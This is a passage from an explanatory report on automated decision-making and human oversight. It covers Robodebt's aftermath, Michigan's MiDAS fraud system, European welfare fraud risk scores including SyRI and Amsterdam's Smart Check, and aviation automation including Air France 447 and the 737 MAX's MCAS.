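On November 19, 2019, the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone. Later that month it conceded a second case, brought by Deanna Amato. The inquiry's terms of reference, reprinted by barnoldlaw (2022), record that the Federal Court declared her debt invalid with the government's consent. The government closed the scheme in June 2020. The litigation and the legal opinion it forced the department to seek therefore triggered the reversal, although officials had known about the underlying fault since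 2014.

The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion, according to Self Employed Australia's extracts. The scheme saved an estimated A$406 million and cost A$971 million to run and wind up, so it lost about A$565 million. The commission also heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the department pursued them for debts, and it was confident that there had been other such deaths.

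A class action produced a first settlement in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. It paid about A$112 million in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, after the commission had revealed how much officials knew. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and A$60 million for administration, according to Austaxpolicy's *Government settles Robodebt class action appeal*. Together these amounts make up the A$548.5 million in the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The agreement was subject to the court's approval, and late registration for a share of the money closed on May 15, 2026.

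Few individuals have faced consequences. In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two former officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled Social Services staff while they prepared the 2015 cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission referred neither to prosecutors, because a criminal court could not use their most important admissions. It cleared the other four, including Morrison. SBS's *Robodebt inquiry clears Scott Morrison but finds two others corrupt* reports that Morrison did not realise the departments' advice was misleading, and that the commission blamed this on the departments' failings.

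### How Michigan's software inferred fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in October 2013. Under Robodebt, the Australian government mostly alleged that people had been overpaid, whereas Michigan used MiDAS to accuse people of fraud, which means lying on purpose.

A federal appeals court described the process, as claimants alleged it, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). The software looked for conflicts between a claimant's records and an employer's. It then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had deliberately given false information. If the claimant didn't reply within ten days, or gave certain answers, the system automatically determined that they had committed fraud.

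The claimants also alleged that the software spread earnings evenly over a three-month quarter, which would repeat Robodebt's error on a smaller scale. A man who earned $2,600 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter and then claimed benefits for nine weeks would appear to have hidden earnings of $200 a week.

Michigan's penalties were much harsher than Australia's. The state could demand the benefits back, add a penalty of up to four times their value, and charge interest. Someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest, compared with A$1,100 for an A$1,000 overpayment under Robodebt. Michigan could take the money from wages and tax refunds.

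Failing to answer a questionnaire is poor evidence that someone lied, especially if the questionnaire never reached them. According to Government Technology, MiDAS examined cases as far back as 2007, so some of the accused had stopped claiming years earlier. The state auditor later found that in 2014 the agency had not given accused people proper notice, which kept them from appealing in time (Open Minds, *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud*, 2017).

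### Error rates and lawsuits

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state agency first reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). The often repeated claim that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time comes from this review, which covered only part of the agency's caseload.

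Those were cases the software had decided without staff. The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which employees had some part. By May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Cases with staff involvement had far fewer errors, though wrongly accusing people of fraud almost half the time is still very bad. Staff involvement may not explain the whole difference, because the agency had also been in contact with the claimants in these cases.

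The completed review covered more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed. The agency reversed about 44,000 of them, or roughly 70%, and said it would refund $20.8 million, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). The 70% figure is the best estimate of the overall error rate. Another common figure, 92%, comes from appeals, where judges upheld 8% of the fraud findings. Like the appeals against Cigna's denials, these appeals are a poor guide to the cases nobody appealed.

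Claimants sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases by itself that August. The agency formally committed to the change in a settlement in early 2017, which it announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017). In *Cahoo*, the appeals court allowed claimants to pursue claims against individual officials for denying them a fair process.

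In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that people could also seek damages from the state for violating their rights under its constitution. Later that year, the state agreed to pay $20 million, about nine years after MiDAS started.

### Why the harm lasted after officials knew

Michigan took away the software's authority after 22 months, while Australia kept using income averaging for more than four years. But stopping the software did not cancel its earlier decisions. Michigan's agency took another two years to finish reviewing them, and each accusation and debt stood until the agency reached that case.

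Money is part of the explanation in both places. Australia's government had already counted the savings in its budgets. In Michigan, the fund that received fraud penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*. False accusations therefore appeared in the accounts as income, whereas a lender that wrongly refuses a good borrower loses a customer. The fund's growth doesn't prove that officials kept MiDAS for the revenue.

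Cost alone does not explain why Australia kept the scheme going after 2017, because by then it was becoming clear that the savings would never reach the promised level. The online process had also failed so badly that the department had to hire many temporary workers to answer enquiries.

Fear of blame fits the later years better. The commission inferred that the chief lawyer at Human Services did not recommend independent legal advice in 2017 because senior executives didn't want it. By 2018, recommending it would also have raised the question of why she had not done so before. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later cleared her of corrupt conduct. Even without corruption, every month of delay made an admission more embarrassing for the people who would have had to make it. There is less evidence for Michigan because no inquiry of the same depth has published what its managers knew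 and when.

Both agencies also handled objections one person at a time. A successful appeal cancelled that person's debt and ended the complaint, and most people never appealed. Credit scoring survives partly for the same reason. In these two cases, lawsuits challenging the method were much more effective than thousands of separate disputes.

### What the agencies said in their defence

Australian officials said that averaging was an old practice, that they used it only as a last resort, and that everyone had a chance to correct the figures. The first claim was true but misleading, because before Robodebt staff had seldom used averaging, and usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that the earnings were steady. People could correct the figures only if they received the letter, understood it and still had their records.

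The department also pointed out that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. That rate isn't evidence that the debts were accurate, because averaging created many of them. The department's chief lawyer argued that officials could rely on the best evidence available at the time. The commission replied that even the best available evidence must be capable of proving the debt.

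Michigan's officials defended their response more than they defended the software. Wanda Stokes, who ran the state department that oversaw the agency, said in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017) that they wanted to treat claimants fairly but also had to guard against fraud, "which hurts everyone". To its credit, the agency ended automatic decisions well before the settlement required it to, but only after claimants had sued.

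### What replaced the two systems

Australia abolished Robodebt but still compares welfare and tax records. It now uses Single Touch Payroll, under which employers report wages to the tax office each payday instead of once a year. The department can therefore see roughly when a person earned the money, which removes the main reason for averaging. The commission did not assess the new process in detail, but it recommended that the government get legal advice on whether the data exchanges were lawful.

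The royal commission also called for a consistent law on automated decisions, with published rules and a clear route to review, and for a body to audit the systems. The Australian government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, according to its *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

Michigan kept using MiDAS but took away its power to find people guilty of fraud by itself. From August 2015 staff had to take part in fraud decisions, though the software continued to sort and close cases. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that the agency opened 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022 and closed 72.7% of them in that time, partly through rules built into MiDAS. In November 2022, more than seven years after the restriction, the state chose the consulting firm Deloitte to build a replacement for $78 million,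 according to Bridge Michigan.

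## Fraud risk scores in European welfare systems

European welfare offices have mostly used fraud scores to choose whom to investigate, whereas Robodebt and MiDAS issued findings against people. Officials who defend the scores point out that a person still makes every decision about benefits.

Choosing whom to investigate is also a form of authority, because an investigation can harm someone who has done nothing wrong. Investigators in Amsterdam can demand bank records, summon people to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Payments may arrive late during an investigation. If an office has staff for 1,000 investigations a year and always investigates the people with the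 1,000 highest scores, the scores determine who is investigated, even if they have no effect on what the investigators conclude.

### Why most alarms are false

Fraud scores are used to find something rare. A council representing benefit recipients in Amsterdam put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. Suppose an office scores 10,000 people, 300 of whom are committing fraud, and the score flags 80% of those 300 and 10% of the other 9,700.

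| | Committing fraud | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 240 | 970 | 1,210 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 8,730 | 8,790 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The score classifies almost 90% of people correctly, yet 970 of the 1,210 people it flags, or 80%, are honest. There are so many more honest people that a modest error rate among them produces more flags than all the fraud put together. If *b* is the base rate of fraud, *t* the share of fraudsters flagged and *f* the share of honest people flagged, then

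share of flagged people who are honest = (1 − b)f ÷ [(1 − b)f + bt].

If 30% of people were committing fraud, only 23% of those flagged by the same score would be honest. If 3% were, the office would have to flag no more than about 2.5% of honest people, and still catch 80% of the fraud, to bring the honest share of those flagged down to half.

The same figures also support the case for using these scores. If the office investigated 1,210 people at random, it would find about 36 frauds instead of 240. To find 240, it would have to investigate about 8,000 people, of whom 7,760 would be honest. Targeting therefore spares almost 6,800 honest people an investigation. Checking everyone would subject even more honest people to investigation. Amsterdam did roughly that until 2007, under a policy of visiting every applicant at home. Letting caseworkers choose whom to investigate is also a form of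 targeting, though usually a less consistent one. More than half of Amsterdam's investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city.

Random checks, however, spread the burden evenly, while a score may pick the same kinds of people month after month. They also let an office measure how well the score works. An office that investigates only flagged people never discovers the 60 frauds the score missed, and if it retrains the model on those investigations, the model learns to keep flagging similar people. An office can get some of the benefits of both methods by using a score to choose most of its checks and choosing the rest at random.

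### SyRI and the Hague court

Systeem Risico Indicatie, or SyRI, was a Dutch government system that linked databases to look for benefit fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. It received a specific legal basis in 2014. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes how a SyRI project worked.

1. Public bodies such as municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax authority asked the social affairs minister to run a project, usually in a particular neighbourhood.
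2. A separate foundation combined their files and replaced names and addresses with codes.
3. Software awarded points for each risk indicator, with more points for rarer ones, and marked the cases that reached a cutoff.
4. Analysts at the labour inspectorate received the decoded records of those cases, looked for errors and chose which ones to report.
5. The public bodies received the risk reports and decided whether to investigate.

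The law allowed 17 categories of data, including debts, education, housing and health insurance. One possible indicator was having several lock-up garages in a neighbourhood and registering several vehicles in a short time. Officials could keep a risk report for two years without telling the person it concerned.

The government ran only five projects under the 2014 law, all in what it considered problem districts. In the town of Capelle aan den IJssel, the system produced 137 reports on people, which led to 41 addresses. Tamara van Ark, the minister responsible, told a member of parliament that none of these reports played any part in the investigations (Buitenweg and Van Ark, *Vragen van het lid Buitenweg (GroenLinks) aan de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken*, 2019). Some data fields contained wrong entries, so the links between files did not work properly.

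A group of civil rights organisations sued, and on February 5, 2020, the court ruled that the SyRI legislation violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had described the software as a simple decision tree but refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that people would change their behaviour to avoid being flagged. So the judges couldn't check the description. They accepted that linking so much data might produce biased results, and held that the analysts' review was an insufficient safeguard because how they made the final selection was also secret.

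The court agreed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and said risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves. It did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, and it left open whether a risk report broke the European rule on automated decisions.

Van Ark chose not to appeal. In her letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid* (2020), she conceded that SyRI had not proved effective and gave this as one reason for her decision. She also explained that no projects were running and that no new requests had arrived for some time. The court's ruling triggered SyRI's abolition, but the government hardly used the system and so lost little by obeying. Van Ark still wanted to develop a new instrument with better privacy safeguards.

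### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal involved a different algorithm from SyRI and did far more harm. Some accounts understandably merge the two, because they had institutions in common. Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* found that neighbourhood anti-fraud projects had also used the benefits authority's risk model from the childcare scandal to flag addresses. The group of government bodies that steered those projects also advised the minister on SyRI.

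The Dutch tax authority used a risk model to score parents' applications for childcare benefits, and staff checked those with high scores by hand. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk, and in 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled that this was discriminatory. Families could also come under suspicion through their childcare agency. Officials investigated agencies and stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they used a suspected one.

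The recovery rules left suspected parents with large debts. For example, a parent whose childcare cost €12,000 a year might receive €10,000 from the state and have to pay the other €2,000 herself. If she could prove only €1,700 of her own payments, officials could demand the entire €10,000 back. The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, upheld this approach for years. Officials also refused affordable payment plans to parents they judged to have acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

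According to the Pulitzer Center, nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, were falsely accused of fraud over six years. The Council of State abandoned the harsh interpretation in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry in December 2020 blamed ministers, officials, legislators and judges, and the government resigned in January 2021.

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm helped decide which families officials examined, and its use of nationality made that choice unfair. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives the algorithm a leading role in the scandal, but a parent whom officials had picked at random would have received the same demand for €10,000. A fairer score would have changed which families were harmed, but ending the harm required changes to the rules and to how officials applied them.

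The tax authority also closed a fraud detection system of its own after the SyRI ruling, while the data protection authority was investigating it, according to the Digital Freedom Fund's *The SyRI Victory*.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair score

Amsterdam began designing a score called Smart Check in 2019, hoping to avoid the mistakes of earlier systems. The city had previously used a Fraud Scorecard that counted gender, parenthood, education and neighbourhood as risk factors. Smart Check would screen welfare applications and replace caseworkers' first judgement about which ones to investigate. The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share finding real problems, and expected to save €2.4 million a year.

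The system had extensive safeguards. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. It was an explainable boosting machine, which lets staff see how each fact affects the score. The city consulted its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, and disclosed several versions of the model to journalists. According to *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, one employee would check each flagged application, another would investigate it and a third would decide on the benefit. Staff also received training and instructions to keep them from relying too heavily on the model.

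The Participation Council, which represented benefit recipients, opposed the project from the start. In March 2022 it called on the city to stop, arguing that such heavy use of personal data was disproportionate when so few applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed some variables, including age, but continued the project.

To test for bias, staff scored applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

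| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures but against Dutch applicants by the last, since flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be mistaken. Northpointe and ProPublica had disagreed over COMPAS because they, too, used different measures of fairness. Amsterdam chose the second measure, the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted the burden of needless investigations to fall equally on different groups.

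The city then reweighted the training data, about 3,400 past investigations. Among applicants whom investigators had considered worth investigating, staff gave less weight to those with a non-Western nationality and more to those with a Western one. Among the remaining applicants, they did the opposite. This weakened the link the model had learned between suspicion and facts associated with nationality. The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few institutions do before replacing people with a model.

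| Screening method | Nationality | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | More wrong flags for Dutch applicants | More for women |
| Original model | 30% more likely for non-Dutch applicants | 14% more likely for men |
| Reweighted model, in testing | Roughly equal | Still more for men |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | More for Dutch applicants | 22% more likely for women |

In testing, the reweighted model seemed fair by the city's measure and 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But correcting one gap had widened the difference between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of flags that were wrong, as well as the gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked.

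The pilot ran in the spring and summer of 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction, and the model flagged more people than caseworkers had without being better at finding applications worth investigating. It flagged more people partly because more than half of its training cases were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks the city could have fixed the excess flags by raising the cutoff, but found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may have contributed to the reversal, because dividing 1,600 applications into small groups leaves few wrong flags in each.

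Openresearch.amsterdam, a city research site, gives a more favourable account, in which the model appeared to outperform the old method and the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports' account of the model's performance is better documented because it published results that city staff had calculated from the real data. However, the city could not reproduce all of its earlier figures. A clean comparison with the caseworkers' screening was impossible because the model had replaced it during the pilot.

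In both accounts, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city could not be sure that the model did not discriminate. He later told the council that he would have found a biased pilot very hard to justify and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about another year to improve the model. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

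The decision sent applications back to caseworkers whose bias the city had just measured. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city required the model to be demonstrably free of discrimination, a standard that nobody had applied to the caseworkers, rather than simply choosing the more accurate of the two methods. It is arguably reasonable to be stricter with a model, since it applies the same bias to every applicant, but that does not make the caseworkers' bias acceptable. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times.

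Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, argued that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain districts, and that such biases would be hard to detect. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. In May 2026 a Dutch commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because it risked discrimination, according to NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* (2026).

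### Sweden, Denmark and France

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a risk profile to choose which claims for temporary parental benefit to check. Parents receive this benefit when they miss work to care for a sick child. In 2018 an official inspectorate found that the profile did not treat applicants equally, but the agency rejected the analysis, according to Lighthouse Reports (2024). A data protection officer at the agency warned in 2020 that it had no legal basis for profiling people, Computer Weekly reports.

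The national data protection authority, IMY, opened an inspection in June 2025, according to its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*. The agency stopped using the profile before the inspection ended, and IMY closed the case. The inspection therefore appears to have prompted the agency to stop, seven years after the first official finding of unequal treatment. Computer Weekly reports that the agency has no current plan to resume using the profile, but no order required it to stop.

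In Denmark, Amnesty International spent two years studying the fraud-control algorithms of the national benefits authority, Udbetaling Danmark. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, the contractor NNIT cited confidentiality when the researchers asked about its contracts. Amnesty publicly criticised the algorithms in 2024, but a campaign group can't compel an agency to disclose a model or stop using it.

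The French system has been under legal challenge since October 2024 and has kept its authority. CNAF, the family benefits agency, analyses data on more than 32 million people and calculates over 13 million scores a month, according to ENAR's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026). Low income and unemployment raise a person's score. CNAF calls the model a decision aid that helps inspectors choose files. According to its 2026 description of the model, inspectors also select files because of inconsistencies or third-party reports.

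Fifteen organisations asked the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to ban the score, and ten more joined them in January 2026. The French ombudsman had supported the discrimination claim in an opinion to the court, according to La Quadrature du Net (2026), the digital rights group that leads the case. The claimants also obtained an internal CNAF study from 2025 that, according to Solidaires, a trade union federation, recognised the algorithm's discriminatory effects.

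CNAF defends its risk score partly by citing results. It reports detecting €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024. These totals cover all its checks, so they don't show how much the score contributed or how many honest people it flagged. In November 2025, an ethics working group at the agency acknowledged that it would be difficult to avoid a debate about random checks (Cnaf, 2025).

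In January 2026 CNAF introduced a new model and published it, having previously refused to release the source code. CNAF says it also set up an ethics committee that includes benefit recipients' associations. These changes address some of the complaints about secrecy, which had been decisive against SyRI, but the score can still be used to select people. They also complicate the lawsuit, because it challenges a decision made when CNAF used the 2018 model. According to La Quadrature du Net, the claimants asked for a copy of that model on January 28 and had received no reply when they filed their next arguments in February.

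## Automation supervised by pilots and drivers

Under supervised authority, a machine controls something continuously while a human monitors it and must take over if it fails. On the scale of authority this counts as "acts unless vetoed", though the veto is harder to use. A loan officer who stops a refusal letter can put the file aside until tomorrow, but a pilot may have only a few seconds to correct a machine. A pilot who disconnects the autopilot must also fly the aircraft immediately, perhaps without knowing what went wrong.

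### From autopilots to limits on the pilot

In 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past a crowd in Paris with his hands in the air while his mechanic stood on the wing. Gyroscopes sensed when the aircraft tilted and moved the controls to level it. By the 1930s airliners had autopilots that could hold a course and an altitude. Pilots could trust these devices fairly easily, because a mistake at cruising height left them time to correct it.

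Pilots have almost no time to step in if automation fails during landing. British engineers worked on automatic landing because fog often closed London's airports, and in June 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers. British regulators wanted the system to cause no more than one fatal accident in ten million landings. Nobody could prove that by counting landings, so engineers calculated the risk from the failure rates of the parts and added backups until it was low enough.

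Suppose one autopilot channel fails in 1 of every 100,000 landings. Two independent channels would both fail in only 1 of every 10 billion. But if two channels disagree, the system cannot determine which is wrong, so it disconnects and the pilot has to land. With three channels, the system can follow the two that agree and finish the landing. Regulators therefore gave the two designs different authority. Pilots typically have to see the runway by the time they are 50 feet above it if the system disconnects after one fault, but they may land without seeing it first if the system keeps working after a fault.

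Certification rules now apply the same principle to the whole aircraft, requiring failures with worse effects to be rarer.

| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|
| Major: more work for the crew, smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous: serious injuries or a crew close to its limits | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic: loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

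A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would suffer a failure with a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour about once every 333 years. The standards also prohibit any single fault from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely the fault is. These standards are demanding, but they depend on engineers classifying the severity of each failure correctly, and the correct classification is often based on how they expect the pilots to respond.

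Fly-by-wire gave computers the authority to limit a pilot's commands. The pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the surfaces on the wings and tail. On the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the computers normally prevent the pilot from banking the aircraft beyond 67 degrees, exceeding 2.5 times the force of gravity or stalling the wings. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift.

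Boeing chose softer limits for the 777, which entered service in 1995. If the pilot banks past about 35 degrees, the controls push back and the aircraft rolls towards level when she lets go. But a pilot who keeps pushing can bank as steeply as she likes.

Airbus's approach helps when a mountain appears ahead, because the pilot can pull back as hard as possible without worrying about stalling or breaking the wings. The argument for Boeing's approach is that designers can't foresee every emergency. In 1985 the crew of a China Airlines 747 recovered from a fall of about 30,000 feet by pulling up at roughly five times the force of gravity, which damaged the aircraft but saved everyone on board. A hard limit of 2.5 times might have made that recovery impossible, though an aircraft with hard limits might also have stayed out of the dive. Accident rates don't show which approach is safer, because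 Airbus and Boeing aircraft differ in many other ways.

### Why supervising is hard

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can worsen problems with its human operators. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave abnormal situations to people. The operator therefore takes over when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest, after weeks or months of little practice.

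Bainbridge, a British psychologist, also warned that later supervisors of automated plants, unlike the first generation, would never have practised running them by hand. An automated system may therefore have a good safety record in its early years partly because its supervisors learned their skills before it arrived.

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half hour. Athey, Bryan and Gans's model predicts that people stop paying attention when it no longer benefits them, but Mackworth's experiment suggests that even people who are trying will miss things. If so, paying supervisors more or threatening to punish them would have only a limited effect.

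The evidence on lost skill is more mixed than Bainbridge's argument suggests. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator at different levels of automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand reasonably well, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The sample was small, and the pilots knew they were being tested. Still, the results suggest that automation harms pilots' understanding of the situation more than their handling of the controls.

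### Air France 447 and the advice to fly by hand

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The captain had left two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the pitot probes, which measure airspeed, and their readings stopped agreeing. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), French investigators found that the disagreement disconnected the autopilot and switched the flight controls to "alternate law", a mode in which the computers no longer prevent a stall.

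The copilot at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, and the pilots never mentioned it. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute, but the crew never regained control. When the measured speed became very low, the computers rejected the sensor data and the stall warning stopped. It started again when the copilot correctly lowered the nose. The aircraft went from cruising flight into the Atlantic in four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people aboard, according to AeroSafety World (2012).

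The automation gave the pilots full authority over the aircraft when they had the least information, and it withdrew the stall protection that had made pulling back on the stick safe in an Airbus. This is close to what Bainbridge described, though poor equipment also mattered. AVweb reports that Airbus and Air France already knew the probes were weak and had begun replacing them two days before the crash. Europe's regulator had reviewed earlier icing incidents and decided not to require the change.

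In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Data from ordinary flights had shown an increase in handling errors, so Air France 447 was at most one of several reasons for the advice. The advice returned some flying time from autopilots to pilots, but it was not binding on airlines and did not change what autopilots were allowed to do. Three years later, the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA was poorly placed to know how often airline pilots flew by hand.

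Flying by hand also doesn't prepare pilots for some emergencies, because they mostly do it at low altitude in good weather. The Air France crew had to control a large jet in thin air at night. The FAA responded more strongly with a separate rule that required American airlines, by 2019, to train pilots in simulators to recover from full stalls. The 2009 crash of a commuter plane near Buffalo was a major reason for that rule.

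### How MCAS worked on the 737 MAX

The engines on Boeing's 737 MAX are larger than those on the previous 737 and sit higher and farther forward. In a few unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall, they made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, became too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down.

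*Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what went wrong. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in level flight. It moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees, so a full command took about nine seconds.

Pilots could stop MCAS temporarily with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But releasing the switches reset the system, and five seconds later it pushed the nose down again if the sensor was still wrong. Each time, it moved the stabiliser by the same amount, regardless of its starting position.

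If MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees each time and the pilot moves it back 1.5, the stabiliser ends each cycle 1 degree further from its starting position. The second command takes it to 3.5 degrees and the third to 4.5. Although the pilot reverses most of each command, the aircraft becomes steadily harder to control, and eventually pulling on the column can't overcome the stabiliser.

Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS command in normal flight as "major", two levels less severe than "catastrophic", because it expected pilots to recognise the problem and counter it promptly. That classification allowed MCAS to rely on a single sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time. Boeing had also left MCAS out of its instructions to pilots, so the people it relied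 on to correct the system did not know it existed.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after taking off from Jakarta on October 29, 2018, killing 189 people. A repair shop had miscalibrated a sensor used by MCAS, software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down. On the aircraft's previous flight, the crew had encountered the same fault, cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. The FAA concluded that an average crew with no warning could do the same. The earlier flight was weak evidence for this, especially since an off-duty third pilot had been in the cockpit. On November 7 the FAA ordered airlines to use a revised emergency procedure, but it left MCAS's authority unchanged while Boeing worked on the software.

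Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew cut power to the stabiliser motor, as the procedure required, but then could not move the stabiliser with the hand-operated wheel. An override in the manual is of little use if the crew lacks the time or strength to carry it out.

According to *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* (Fehrm, 2020), Ethiopia grounded its 737 MAX aircraft on the day of the second crash, and China followed the next day. The FAA waited until March 13, when satellite data and wreckage linked the two crashes. The underlying fault had been in the design since before the aircraft's first passenger flight.

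The grounding lasted 20 months. The FAA then let the aircraft fly again with tighter limits on MCAS.

| | Original MCAS | MCAS after November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | One | Two, and it does not act if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Number of commands | Could repeat five seconds after the pilot released the trim switch | One each time the angle of attack becomes too high |
| Reset | Releasing the trim switch | Only after the angle falls well below the threshold |
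| Stabiliser movement | Up to 2.5 degrees per command, with no limit on the total | Up to 2.5 degrees in total for each high-angle event |
| Control left to the pilot | Repeated commands could overpower the column | MCAS stops while the column alone can still control the nose |

Boeing also made every MAX warn pilots when its two sensors disagree. Previously, the warning worked only for airlines that bought an optional display. A second check compares the aircraft's two flight computers and shuts down faulty stabiliser commands, so safety no longer depends on how fast the pilots react. Pilots had to complete special training before flying the aircraft again.

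The FAA grounded the 737 MAX and then restricted MCAS, but did not abolish it. Without MCAS, the aircraft would not meet the regulations on how the controls should feel, and Boeing had offered no comparable replacement. Limiting the software was much easier than redesigning the aircraft around its engines. The FAA was partly reviewing its own earlier approval, which is a reason to read its summary with some care. However, foreign regulators and an outside technical board also examined the changes.

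### The Überlingen collision

Another crash led regulators to give a machine more authority. On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner from Moscow and a DHL cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet above southern Germany. Both had a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks signals from nearby aircraft. If a collision looks close, the two aircraft's systems coordinate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

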